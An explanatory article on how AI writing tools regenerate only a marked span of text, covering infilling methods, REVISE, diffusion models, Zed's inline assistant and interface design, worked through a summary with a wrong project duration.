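# Correcting Machine-Written Text by Regenerating Only the Faulty Passage

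## What does it mean to regenerate only the faulty part of a text?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on language models, which are programs that write text. A model's text is often sound except for a phrase or a sentence. Some writing tools let a person mark only that part, and the model rewrites it and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers were building early forms of this for translators in the late 1990s, and it was added to the big chatbots in 2024.

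The span is the stretch of text the person marks. It has to be continuous, but it can be a single word or several paragraphs. The text before it is the prefix and the text after it is the suffix, and the tool keeps both. The replacement is the new text the model proposes for the span.

A machine-written summary of a report on a building project reads, "Work begins in March 2027 and takes eighteen months. The barrier will therefore be ready before the winter of 2028." According to the report, the work takes thirty months. A reader who has the report notices the difference and marks "eighteen months". Those two words are the span. The prefix is "Work begins in March 2027 and takes", and the suffix runs from the full stop after "months" to the end of the summary.

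### How a language model writes

Most language models produce text in tokens, small units that are each a word or a piece of one. At every step the model takes the text so far and computes, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole passage of n tokens is therefore a product of single steps, where the upright bar means "given":

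p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The software usually picks words with some randomness, so two runs from the same starting text can produce different wording. A tool can use this to offer several replacements for one span.

Every factor in the product depends only on what came earlier. This does no harm when the model writes a text from start to finish, since nothing later exists yet, but it matters a good deal when the gap is in the middle. From the prefix alone, a model could continue "Work begins in March 2027 and takes" with "place in three phases, the first of which". That is good English, but it does not lead into the suffix, which is a full stop and a sentence about when the barrier will be ready. The OpenAI paper *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022) compares two probabilities to see how much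 the suffix helps. An ordinary model gives p(middle | prefix). A tool for correcting spans needs p(middle | prefix, suffix), which comes from a model that can also use the suffix.

This second kind of writing is called infilling, which means generating text for a gap while taking account of the text on both sides. Donahue, Lee and Liang (2020), in *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks*, treat ordinary writing as the special case in which the gap comes at the end of the document. They point out that an infilling method has to determine how many tokens go into the gap as well as which ones, and that a gap rarely has a single right filling. In the summary, for example, either "thirty months" or "two and a half years" would fit.

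That second point makes quality hard to measure. A common measure is the overlap score, which counts how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. The best known are BLEU, which comes from translation, and ROUGE, which comes from summarisation. Suppose the reference filling is "thirty months". The faulty "eighteen months" shares one of its two words with the reference, while the correct "two and a half years" shares none. Donahue and colleagues reject overlap scores for infilling for this reason; in their example, "a sandwich" is a realistic filling where the original had "leftover pasta". Other researchers still use the scores because a computer can apply them to thousands of replacements in minutes. The scores are tolerable for comparing two models over a large test set, but they are poor evidence that any particular replacement is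 right.

### The correction loop

*Interactive Editing for Text Summarization* (2023) describes REVISE, an editor for machine-written summaries that Xie, Wang and colleagues built at Microsoft. REVISE is a simple example of the whole procedure, and other tools differ mainly in how much of the procedure they offer.

1. The person reads the text, ideally against its source, and decides that something in it is wrong or unsuitable.
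2. The person marks a span. In REVISE it can be at any place in the summary and of any length.
3. The person may add guidance. In some tools this is an instruction, such as "use the figure in the report". In REVISE it is a few opening words, which the tool attaches to the end of the prefix so that the replacement has to continue from them.
4. The model writes one or more replacements. REVISE offers three, and its model works from the source document as well as from the prefix and suffix.
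5. The person accepts a replacement or rejects them all. After a rejection the person can ask again, change the guidance, mark a different span, or give up on the model and type.
6. The person reads the text again with the replacement in it, and either stops or goes back to the second step.

The third step is optional, but without it, a mark on "eighteen months" gives the model only a location. The reader might object to the figure, want it in numerals, or think the summary should not mention the duration at all. Chatbots have tended to use buttons to supply the missing instruction. 9to5Google's *Gemini now lets you tune and modify responses with a prompt* reports that when Gemini first let people select part of an answer, the menu offered Regenerate, Shorter, Longer and Remove, next to an open field for instructions.

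### Other ways of correcting the same fault

A reader who has spotted "eighteen months" can deal with it in at least three ways without a special tool, and these ways divide the work differently.

| Way of correcting | Left to the person | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerating the span | Finding the fault, marking it, judging the replacements | Wording for the span |
| Full regeneration | Judging an entire new text | Writing everything again, including the parts that were satisfactory |
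| Post-editing | Finding the fault and typing the correction | Nothing after the first draft |
| Asking for changes in a chat | Describing the fault in words, then checking what has changed | Working out which passage the person means, and how much to rewrite |

Full regeneration is the easiest method to start, but it leaves the person with the most to check at the end. The new summary may give thirty months, or it may give eighteen again. Either way, sentences that the reader had already checked may come back in different words, so the reader has to check them again. Telling the model to leave the good parts alone reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model still has to write those parts out token by token. Donahue and colleagues make this objection to an earlier infilling method, in which the model produced the complete text with no guarantee that it would copy the kept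 passages exactly. In their own method, the model writes only the missing spans and ordinary code inserts them into the gaps, so the rest of the text stays exactly as it was. This property is called locality. Current models copy far more reliably than the small model of 2020, but they still make occasional errors, so the reader still has to check the copy.

The alternative is post-editing, where the reader corrects the text by hand, for example by replacing "eighteen" with "thirty". A model can probably add little when the fault is this small. It presumably helps more when the reader can tell that a passage is wrong but would have to work to find better wording. In *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 people about different ways of producing a summary with a machine. The participants disagreed about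 post-editing. Some expected it to save a lot of time, but one thought that turning the machine's draft into their own style would be as much work as writing from scratch.

In a chat, the user describes the fault and the model often replies with a whole new version of the text. According to Coursera's guide to ChatGPT's editing tools, people then go back and forth between the old and new versions or copy the changes by hand into a word processor. Marking the faulty span shows the model where the fault is and gives it some indication of how much to change. OpenAI reports in *Introducing canvas* (2024) that it trained its model to make a targeted edit when the user had selected text and to favour a full rewrite otherwise.

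Regenerating a span has no row of its own in the standard classification. Cheng and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the ways of sharing the work into five:

- guiding the model before it writes
- choosing among finished texts, or rating them
- post-editing
- interactive editing, in which the model rewrites in response to each edit
- writing oneself with the model's suggestions

Span regeneration borrows from two of these. It is interactive editing in which the model changes only one place, and it usually ends with the user choosing among options. Interactive editing worried the interviewees because a small edit could change text they had already settled; one said it could "really start to ripple". Another said that choosing became "a matter of picking the least bad one" if none of the options was good enough. Confining the model to the span partly addresses the first complaint but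 not the second. The interviewees were reacting to a design, though, and the researchers had written the "machine" texts themselves, so we can't tell from the interviews how people would respond to a real model's replacements.

### Where the technique comes from

The first such systems were for interactive machine translation, which George Foster and colleagues proposed in 1997 and the Canadian project TransType developed. The program predicts the rest of a sentence while the translator types. When the translator corrects a word, the program keeps everything up to that word and proposes a new ending. Most later systems also worked from left to right, so a correction near the start of a sentence could change everything after it. *QuickEdit* (Grangier and Auli, 2017) let people cross out words anywhere in a sentence, and the model then rewrote the sentence without them. Meanwhile, other researchers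 were training models to fill gaps in text. *Text Infilling* (2019) still presented this as a new task. Donahue, Lee and Liang trained an off-the-shelf model to do it in 2020, and in 2022 Bavarian and colleagues found that a model could learn it during normal training without getting worse at ordinary writing. REVISE adapted their method to summaries a year later.

Chatbots soon added similar tools. The 4 March 2024 entry in Google's *Release updates* (2025) announced that Gemini users could select part of a response and give an instruction to get a new version. In October 2024, OpenAI launched canvas, a separate window for editing drafts beside the chat. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can now also put a draft into a "writing block" that the user edits inside the conversation. Keverenge's *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste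 dance with Google Docs* (2026) reported in September on the newest development, a workspace where several people and the model edit the same pages.

### Getting the right text and overseeing the system

Google described its 2024 feature as a way to give people "more control over your creative process". The Fox Business article *Google releases new Gemini update to give users ‘more control’* described it as an effort to give users "greater oversight", which sounds similar but raises different questions.

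Whether a person gets the text they want is a separate question from whether they can oversee the system that wrote it. The first can be judged by whether the figure is now right, whether the passage reads well, and how long the correction took. Oversight here means a person's ability to detect that a system is going wrong and to prevent or stop the harm, and a good replacement is not enough to establish it. The reader of the barrier summary had to notice the wrong figure before any tool could help, and then had to choose from wording that the model supplied. The model may be unchanged afterwards, so it could write "eighteen months" again for the next person who asks for a summary of the same report.

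Most of the people Cheng and colleagues interviewed wanted at least to proofread a machine's summary before it went out. One described this as a duty, saying "we're always responsible for overseeing what the computer does." The same person expected most people to simply accept a machine's summary.

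## How does a model write a replacement that fits on both sides?

A left-to-right model can't see the suffix that its replacement has to lead into. Some notation makes the goal exact. Let m be the replacement, p the prefix, s the suffix and d the source document (here, the report on the building project), and let a capital P stand for probability. A tool for correcting spans should draw its replacements from

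P(m | p, s, d)

which is the probability of a replacement given the text on both sides and the source. A left-to-right model doesn't supply this number directly. Bayes' rule breaks it into numbers that the model does supply:

P(m | p, s, d) = P(m | p, d) × P(s | p, m, d) / P(s | p, d)

The denominator doesn't contain m. It is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one comes out ahead, and we can drop it:

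P(m | p, s, d) ∝ P(m | p, d) × P(s | p, m, d)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The plausibility of a replacement, P(m | p, d), is how likely it is to follow the prefix, given the source. Its fit, P(s | p, m, d), is how likely the suffix is once the replacement is in place. An ordinary model can compute both, since each requires only predicting text from left to right. The continuation "place in three phases, the first of which" has reasonable plausibility but almost no fit, because a full stop comes next in the summary.

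### How the suffix can bring the error back

Now put the two candidates for the barrier summary through the formula. The numbers are invented.

| Replacement | Plausibility | Fit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "eighteen months" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| "thirty months" | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The model has the report, so "thirty months" is much more plausible than "eighteen months." But thirty months from March 2027 is September 2029, which contradicts the sentence that follows, "The barrier will therefore be ready before the winter of 2028." Eighteen months from March 2027 is September 2028, which fits that sentence. The wrong answer, "eighteen months," therefore scores higher, by 0.100 to 0.035.

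The formula correctly selects the text that most probably filled the gap, given what comes after it, and "eighteen months" did fill the gap when the model wrote the next sentence. The suffix is good evidence about the middle in most text, but in a correction it may be a consequence of the mistake that the person is trying to remove.

This won't always happen. If the summary had ended after "eighteen months", or had gone on to the cost of the barrier, the suffix would have been about equally likely after either figure, and the choice would have depended on which figure was more plausible. The danger is greatest for faults that the rest of the text builds on, which are often the ones most worth correcting.

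### Why models only approximate the formula

Scoring a replacement is much easier than writing one, as *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) explains for infilling. To score a finished candidate, the software runs the model once over the prefix, candidate and suffix together. To write a candidate token by token, it would need to calculate, at each step, the total probability of all the ways to finish the gap that lead into the suffix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a five-token gap has about 3 × 10²³ possible fillings.

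There is probably no general shortcut for the exact calculation. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that it is #P-hard for a fixed left-to-right model, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. Their proof uses a toy model that writes a random string of zeros and ones, treats the string as a proposed solution, and stops there only if the solution is valid. The probability that the text ends there is the number of valid solutions divided by the number of possible strings. Anyone who could compute that probability quickly could therefore count solutions quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

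This is a worst-case result, and a two-word gap in a summary is much easier to fill because a tool could score a few hundred candidates and keep the best. For longer gaps, developers either search for good candidates without any guarantee of finding them or train a model specially for infilling. Hu and colleagues trained a model with a reward that teaches it to produce each filling about as often as the formula requires. Pachet and Roy point out that practical methods generally distort the probabilities and may be unable to produce some valid fillings at all. In the barrier summary, though, even an exact method would still be more likely to choose "eighteen months".

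### Moving the gap to the end

Donahue and colleagues solved the problem in 2020 by rearranging the training text, without changing the model's design. In the sentence "She ate leftover pasta for lunch," for example, a program replaces "leftover pasta" and "lunch" with a blank marker each. After the sentence it adds a separator and then the two missing pieces, each followed by a closing marker. The model trains on the whole sequence from left to right, as usual. By the time it reaches the missing pieces, it has already read the words on both sides of each gap.

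One test of infilling used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. It removed single sentences from texts and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the real text better. On short stories, perplexity was 27.1 for a model that saw only the text after the gap, 18.3 for one that saw only the text before it, and 15.6 for the infilling model, so the infilling model did use both sides. A test with human judges was less decisive. They tried to pick out the one machine-written sentence in a five-sentence story, and failed 45% of the time with the infilling model and 41% of the time with the model that saw only the text before the gap. With 100 judgements for each model, that difference could easily be chance.

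Bavarian and colleagues used the same trick in a model's main training in 2022. Their software cuts a document at two random points and puts the parts in the order prefix, suffix, middle, with a marker before each part and an end marker after the middle. To fill a gap, a tool gives the model the prefix and suffix, followed by the marker for the middle, and the model writes until it produces the end marker. The researchers rearranged half of the documents in their main runs, but models still wrote ordinary text well when 90% were rearranged.

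Where the cuts fall in training matters a lot, especially for correction, because people's selections can begin in the middle of a word. The researchers removed stretches of computer code that began and ended at arbitrary characters, then checked whether the completed program ran correctly. A model trained on cuts between whole lines succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 10.2% for cuts between tokens and 32.1% for cuts at any character.

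The models also had trouble stopping. Continuing from a prefix is easier than reaching a particular suffix, and wherever the model could stop, the end marker competes with longer fillings that would also make sense. In one case, a model filling a gap in a list of sentences about animals kept adding animals and never connected to the text that followed. Bavarian and colleagues recommend generating several fillings and preferring those that reach the end marker. Cutting off a filling that runs on doesn't help, because it still won't connect to the suffix.

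The largest of these models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, but the method has lasted. In *From Completion to Editing*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) call it the industry standard for code completion, the feature that suggests code as a programmer types.

### REVISE's model for summaries

The infilling models above work only from the surrounding text. In 2023 Xie and colleagues extended the method so that REVISE could use the source document too. They used an encoder-decoder model, which has one part that reads an input and another that writes an output. The encoder receives three things in order, each with a marker in front of it:

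1. the prefix, including any opening words the person has typed for the replacement
2. the suffix
3. the source document

The decoder writes the replacement, followed by an end marker that signals a successful join. The input does not include the text that the person deleted, so in the barrier example nothing would indicate to the model that "eighteen months" had been there or that someone had objected to it.

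The team trained Z-Code++, an existing summarisation model, on the CNN/Daily Mail collection of news articles and their summaries. They split each summary at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, and the model learned to produce the middle.

That was enough for gaps in the middle of a summary but not for edits at the start or end. An edit at the end has no suffix to connect to, and in early experiments the model often failed to stop writing. The team therefore used half of the training for these cases, splitting each summary into only two pieces. For edits at the end, the encoder received the article and the opening piece, and the decoder wrote the closing piece. For edits at the start, the team swapped the two pieces.

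To see which choices mattered, Xie and colleagues trained variants and compared them by ROUGE-1, an overlap score that counts shared single words.

| Version of the model | Middle | Start | End | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 51.79 | 49.51 | 37.36 | 43.32 |
| Without the training for starts and ends | 51.86 | 46.67 | 26.97 | 10.67 |
| Prefix and suffix given to the decoder | 45.72 | 44.25 | 36.32 | 43.37 |

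Without the extra training, the score for edits at the end fell from 37.36 to 26.97, while the score for edits in the middle barely changed. The same variant almost completely failed when asked to write a whole summary with no surrounding text. So, at least in a model of this kind, learning to fill gaps did not carry over to places where one side was missing. Giving the prefix and suffix to the decoder mainly lowered the scores for edits in the middle and at the start.

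They also measured how smoothly each replacement joined the text around it. For the join with the suffix, GPT-3.5 computed the log-probability of the suffix's opening tokens, given the prefix and the replacement. This is close to the logarithm of fit, but GPT-3.5 didn't have the source document. The full model scored −2.97, and the version with the context in the decoder scored −3.84. Scores closer to zero are better.

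These are reasonable tests of infilling but weaker tests of correction. The prefixes and suffixes came from the collection's reference summaries, so the text after each gap had been written to follow a sound passage. A model that put "eighteen months" back into the barrier summary would do very well on the join score. The team's trial with human editors, however, began with machine-written drafts, which is closer to how people would use the tool.

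### Filling positions in any order

Another approach does not write from left to right. Shen, Quach and colleagues (2020), in *Blank Language Models*, built a model that picks a blank, puts one word in it, and can open a new blank on either side of that word. For the barrier summary, it might write "months" with a blank to its left, then fill that blank with "thirty" and open no more. The process ends when no blanks remain, so nobody has to choose the length in advance. The kept words stay where they are.

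Shen and colleagues removed 10% to 50% of the words from posts on Yahoo Answers, leaving many gaps in each. Their model always returned a valid text. A competing model that wrote all the missing pieces in one list, as Donahue's method does, failed on 28% to 47% of the posts, for instance by producing the wrong number of pieces. A tool that replaces one span at a time is much less prone to that kind of mistake.

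Researchers have since built far larger any-order models, known as diffusion language models. Training masks a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to restore them. To write new text, the model starts from a row of masks and predicts all the tokens at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, leaves the other positions masked, and repeats until no masks are left. Each prediction uses the tokens on both sides, so the tool can infill a passage by putting a row of masks between the prefix and the suffix, without rearranging the text. Recent examples include the research preview Gemini Diffusion and the open models LLaDA and Dream (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Predict, Don't Iterate*).

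However, someone has to decide how many masks to put in the row. Xu and colleagues show how closely the output follows the space available. They gave LLaDA the text "I have 13 books, and you have 23 books", followed by "We have", a gap, and "books". The answer, 36, takes two tokens in LLaDA, and with two masks the model wrote "36". They then supplied a single mask but numbered the positions as if there were room for two. The model wrote only "3" or only "6", depending on which side of the mask the unused position number fell on. They also give a coding example that the model solved only when the gap had exactly the right number of tokens.

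The obvious default for a correction tool is to make the replacement as long as the text that the person removed. If every word is one token, removing "eighteen months" leaves two positions. "Thirty months" fits, but "two and a half years" needs five positions, so no model can write it there, however good it is.

Xu and colleagues' solution, which they call PILL, has three stages:

1. The tool puts a single mask in the gap and runs the model once. A small added network reads the model's internal state at the mask and at the nearest tokens on each side, and predicts how long the missing text should be.
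2. The model fills several gaps in parallel, with lengths a little below and above the prediction.
3. The tool scores the results and keeps the best one.

The score in the last stage is another form of the infilling formula, with equal weight on plausibility and fit. Plausibility is the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens after the prefix, and fit is the average log-probability of selected suffix tokens after the candidate. Averaging keeps a long suffix from outweighing a short replacement simply because it has more tokens. With the invented numbers for the barrier summary and two-token candidates, "thirty months" would win if the score covered ten suffix tokens and lose if it covered three, assuming the total fit before averaging is the same in both cases. The number of suffix tokens scored, which users would not see, could therefore decide whether the error comes back.

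Across five diffusion models, PILL beat the strongest earlier method by an average of 4.8 percentage points on code tasks and 6.0 points on text, measured by an overlap score, and ran 1.82 times as fast. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) reports a way to estimate the length without additional training, by correcting for a systematic length bias in the model. The length problem therefore looks manageable, although left-to-right models don't have it in this form.

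According to *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the usual fine-tuning on prompts and responses prevents a diffusion model from filling gaps in the prompt. The model must be trained on masked prompts as well as masked responses. This matters for correction if the user has pasted in the draft, since the draft is then part of the prompt.

### Tagging the selection for a chat model

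Many current tools use no special infilling model. They give a general chat model the whole text with tags around the selection, ask for a new version of the tagged part, and have ordinary software put the answer in place. Zed, a text editor used mainly by programmers, is a good example because its code is public. According to Zed's *Inline Assistant*, the feature sends the selection to a language model "and replaces it with the response". The code shows more of what happens in between:

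1. The person selects a passage and types a request.
2. The software builds a prompt. In the version that came with the code change *inline assistant*, it introduces the file as one that the user will ask to have edited, and explains that tags named "rewrite_this" mark the section to rewrite. The document follows. If the software has shortened it, the prompt mentions that too, as the change by Benfield and Brunsfeld, in *A couple new inline assistant tests (#45049)*, shows.
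3. The model responds by calling one of two tools, which are functions that the software makes available to it. The tool rewrite_section takes the replacement text. The tool failure_message takes a brief explanation or a question for the user.
4. If the model has called rewrite_section, the software swaps the new text for the selection.

The model writes only the replacement, so this step leaves the rest of the document unchanged. An older prompt, *content_prompt.hbs*, also told the model to leave everything outside the tags alone and to make the new section flow with the text around it. In the barrier summary, a strong preference for flow favours "eighteen months".

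The option to decline is unusual and is valuable for correction. An infilling model, by contrast, has to put something in the gap. Under the instructions in *buffer_codegen.rs*, the file that defines Zed's two tools, the model should use failure_message when a request is unclear or when it can't make the change by editing the marked section alone. Suppose someone selects "eighteen months" and types "correct this and keep the summary consistent". The model can't do both inside the selection, but it can use failure_message to tell the user so. If the request is only "use the figure in the report", the model can change the figure, but this leaves a false sentence next to it. The model has to judge whether that is a reason to decline.

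A chat model also receives the faulty words and the request, which REVISE's model does not. It does not automatically receive the source, but Zed lets people attach other files. In the barrier case, the model would have the correct figure of thirty months only if the user attached the report or typed the figure.

Some of this approach's weaknesses are mechanical faults, which are annoying but easy to see. Johansson, in *prompts*, tested an earlier Zed prompt with OpenAI's small model o3-mini and found that it returned the tags or a placeholder along with the text. Johansson fixed this by explicitly telling the model to return only the rewritten section. As late as September 2026, Zed's *Releases* (2026) listed a fix for a bug in which the assistant did nothing if the model produced reasoning before calling its tool.

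Zhang and colleagues tested whether chat models fill gaps in code as well as models trained for the job, counting how often the output matched the missing code exactly. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had infilling training, scored 57.1% on one benchmark. With ordinary chat prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet scored about the same (57.5%), but the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored only 23.9% and 9.0%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem is probably minor with current ones.

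### Keeping the error out

In the barrier example, the suffix is ten times as likely after "eighteen months" as after "thirty months", so "thirty months" scores higher only if it is more than ten times as plausible. With the invented numbers, it is only three and a half times as plausible. An explicit instruction can raise that ratio enough. Suppose that "use the figure in the report" changes the plausibilities to 0.01 for "eighteen months" and 0.95 for "thirty months", and leaves fit unchanged. Multiplying plausibility by fit then gives 0.005 for "eighteen months" and 0.0475 for "thirty months", so the right answer scores more than nine times as high.

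*IGA* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tried building such guidance into an infilling model by replacing the general blank marker with tags for seven purposes, such as giving a cause or drawing a contrast. With the cause tag, the model's output scored 9.0 for overlap with the original text, compared with 4.1 for a model with a plain blank. The tag for biographical details brought no improvement. The list of tags was also fixed, and it had no tag for correcting a wrong figure.

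Free-form instructions are more useful here. In *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth section to the input, next to the prefix, suffix and middle, to hold an instruction in plain language. They trained two code models on this format and compared them with the original models, which received the same instructions. The average share of tasks solved rose from 87.8% to 94.7% on short functions and from 14.7% to 20.7% on code from real projects. Training did not reduce performance when there was no instruction. This is decent evidence that a model can learn to give an instruction more weight than the surrounding text. It is weaker evidence for correction, because the instructions described code that belonged in the gap. They supplied missing information and didn't have to overrule a suffix that conflicted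 with them.

Supplying the opening words has the same effect, but it is stronger. If a REVISE user types "thirty", the model has to continue from that word. When the span is only two words long, this leaves the model little to write.

A tool could also prevent the model from reusing the deleted text, as QuickEdit did. This would block "eighteen months" but not "a year and a half", which repeats the error and fits the suffix just as well.

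The most thorough remedy is to mark more text. If the person selects everything from "eighteen months" to the end of the summary, there is no suffix left to fit, so the formula depends only on plausibility, and "thirty months" scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.2. The model can also write a new closing sentence that gives the right year. But the person has to realise that the second sentence depends on the first, and then has more new text to check.

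Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this on code, in which the model could edit ten lines around the gap as well as fill it. The model first copies out the lines it intends to change, so that the software can find them, and then writes their replacements. For the test, the researchers planted errors within five lines of the missing code. Two standard infilling models got no exact matches, because an exact match required repairing the surrounding lines and they couldn't change those. Among the models that could, two general chat models matched the intended code in 14.0% and 24.5% of cases, and a model trained for the task reached 33.0%.

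## How should people mark a fault and choose a replacement?

A mark on "eighteen months" in the barrier summary shows a tool where the fault is, but not what is wrong or what the reader would accept instead. Designers have found several ways to get this information from the reader, which differ in how much work they require and how much of the text the model may then change.

| What the person does | What the model finds out | What the model may rewrite |
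|---|---|---|
| Corrects the first wrong word | One right word, and that everything before it can stay | Everything after the correction |
| Taps the parts to keep | Which words are right | Everything else |
| Crosses out words | Which words are unwanted | The whole sentence |
| Selects a span and types an instruction | Where the fault is and what the person wants | The span |
| Selects a span and types opening words | Where the fault is and how the replacement begins | The rest of the span |

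### Correcting the first error

In interactive translation, the translator fixes the first error and the model rewrites everything after it. Grangier and Auli describe a 2014 system by Spence Green and colleagues in which the translator accepts the opening of a draft, chooses among likely endings, and repeats this until the sentence is right.

A correction of this kind supplies the right word and also indicates that the text before it needs no change. If the reader of the barrier summary types "thirty" over "eighteen", the model can keep "Work begins in March 2027 and takes". The old closing sentence is removed, so it can't lead the model to repeat the eighteen-month figure, and the model can write that the barrier will be ready before the winter of 2029.

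The method discards any good text that follows the error. Translators can accept this because they usually work one sentence at a time, but in a five-page report, a correction in the second line would discard almost the whole document. The method also requires the person to know the right word, so it does little to help someone who can see that a sentence is clumsy but can't think of a better one.

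### Keeping some words and crossing out others

A 2015 design by Benjamin Marie and Aurélien Max let people mark the good parts instead. As Grangier and Auli explain, the user labelled each stretch that should appear in the final translation, and the system treated everything else as unwanted. The system worked from a large table of phrases and their translations, so it could delete every entry that might produce the rejected words. Marking the good parts is efficient when most of a draft is bad, but in the barrier summary, the reader would have to mark two long stretches as good to reject the two words between them.

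QuickEdit, Grangier and Auli's own system from 2017, reversed this. The person crosses out only the unwanted words, and the software bans them from the new sentence. The model also reads the marked sentence alongside the original-language sentence, so it can keep what was good and adjust the grammar around the changes. One version reworded English sentences without a foreign-language original, turning "This is truly essential for our nation" into "This is really vital for our nation".

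Crossing out a word bans it but doesn't indicate what should replace it. In one test, a German sentence said that investors had not let the US government's inability to pay unsettle them. The first translation had them "being obscured by" it, and QuickEdit changed this to "being insane by" it. The ban also covers the whole sentence, so crossing out one unwanted "the" removes all the others.

### What the QuickEdit results show

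Grangier and Auli measured QuickEdit with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation. For English to French, the first translations scored 40.2. As a baseline, they banned the original translation system from using the crossed-out words, and it scored 47.8. QuickEdit scored 53.4.

In this test, a program simulated the user. It compared each machine translation with a hidden reference translation and crossed out every word that the reference didn't contain. BLEU then compared the new translation with the same reference. The marks therefore gave the model some information about the reference used to score it.

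For example, suppose the reference for the barrier summary has "thirty months" and the machine has written "two and a half years". A real editor would leave the machine's phrase alone because nothing is wrong with it, but the program would cross out all five words, as long as the reference didn't use them elsewhere. If the model then wrote "thirty months", the score would go up even though the text was no better.

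A version of QuickEdit without access to the English original still scored 51.3 in French, well above the baseline, which did have access. Some of that gain probably came from training on machine translations paired with human ones, from which the model could have learned to repair typical mistakes. But without the original, it couldn't check whether a translation had the right meaning, so much of the rest presumably came from information in the marks.

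The simulated user was also unusually thorough. In a German-to-English test, QuickEdit had only a small advantage over the baseline when the simulated user marked one or two words per sentence, and the advantage grew as it marked more. People who want to save effort would tend to mark few words, which is when QuickEdit helped least.

Grangier and Auli acknowledged the simulation and left a study with real editors for later. Human judges accepted 72% of QuickEdit's paraphrases as valid, compared with 56% for an earlier system, but a program had chosen the words to change in that test too. So the experiments are good evidence that a model can use crossed-out words, but they don't measure how much a translator would gain.

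### Telling the model what is wanted

A typed instruction can express some requests that no pattern of marks, such as crossed-out words, can. In the forum post *A 170-page real-world case study*, a ChatGPT user who described a long drafting project gave the example of a sentence that has to become "firmer without becoming aggressive".

Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2020), in *Text Editing by Command*, tested how much an instruction helps a model edit a sentence. They collected nearly 12 million single-sentence edits from Wikipedia's revision history and used each editor's comment as a stand-in for an instruction. Their model received the old sentence, the text around it, the comment, and web search snippets that might contain the facts it needed. They counted how often the model produced exactly the sentence the editor had written.

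| What the model received | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Everything | 30% |
| Everything except the comment | 20% |
| Everything except the search snippets | 18% |
| Only the old sentence | 17% |

The model is small by today's standards and exact match is a strict test, so the absolute scores matter less than the finding that removing the facts lowered the score about as much as removing the instruction. One edit in the collection changes the year of a wedding from 1874 to 1871, and an instruction to correct the year doesn't help a model that has no way to find the right one. The snippets were also better than an ordinary search would have produced, because the researchers searched with keywords from the finished sentence. They assumed that a real user would supply the relevant material, which in the barrier case means attaching the report.

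Typing an instruction also takes effort. In a sample of these edits, the median comment was three words long, and the median edit added or removed three words in total. This suggests that explaining a typical small correction takes about as much typing as making it, though the comparison is rough because Wikipedia editors write their comments for each other, not for a machine. An instruction is worth typing when the change is large, or when the person knows what is wrong but not how to fix it.

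Buttons save typing by offering a few fixed instructions. Xu, Crego and Yvon (2022), in *Bilingual Synchronization*, tested a similar kind of hint with a model that repairs out-of-date translations, specifying whether each translation needed an insertion, a substitution or a deletion. The average BLEU score for English to French rose only from 84.1 to 84.7, perhaps because the model could usually infer the type of edit by comparing the translation with the original. The gain was larger, from 67.9 to 72.7, when the model had to restore details that people had cut to shorten a translation. Those details were minor, so the model may have missed them without the hint. Gemini's buttons for a shorter or longer version supply the same kind of information. They can change a passage's length, but they can't supply a correct fact, such as how many months the building work takes.

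Supplying the first words of the replacement, as in REVISE, is more exact than pressing a button and quicker than writing a full instruction. It suits a person who knows how the replacement should start and wants help with the rest. It works less well for a reader who wants a different tone, since a gentler sentence can begin in many ways.

### How many replacements, and how different?

The main reason to offer more than one replacement is that people who can't say what they want may still recognise it. REVISE shows three. But the replacements may be too similar to give people a real choice. In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, Arnold and Kim (2025) give the example of a Wikipedia editor who is describing a book and is offered "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking" as the next words. The editor wants none of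 them because all three exaggerate in the same way.

The most probable options are often variations on one idea. A designer can make the options more varied, but the kind of variety matters. To replace "eighteen months" in a summary, a tool might offer "thirty months", "30 months" and "two and a half years". These differ only in style, and any of them would correct the summary. If it instead offered "thirty months", "two years" and "about a year", those would be three different claims, and only someone with the original report open could choose safely among them. Such a list could still be useful as a warning that the model is unsure.

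Longer lists also take longer to read, and each option may contain a new mistake. A simple filter can remove options that aren't worth reading. Faltings and colleagues had their software keep the five best candidates and discard any that just repeated the original sentence.

### Showing the change and going back

Two Microsoft products handle rewrite requests differently. In Copilot Pages, an editor attached to the company's Copilot chatbot, the user highlights text and asks for a rewrite. According to Microsoft's *Using Copilot Pages*, a panel then shows the proposed revisions, and the user selects Apply Revision or Reject. In the version for Microsoft 365, the company's office software, the user highlights text, selects Ask Copilot and types a prompt, and Microsoft says "Copilot will revise the content for you".

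People often do nothing, so when a tool edits in place, the new text stays unless someone objects. A tool that shows a proposal first keeps the old text unless the person accepts the new one. It also keeps the old wording in view, so the person can compare the two instead of relying on memory. Microsoft advises users of the 365 version to check the page after edits so that they don't lose important details. It has also warned that asking the chat to update a page might remove some content from earlier conversations.

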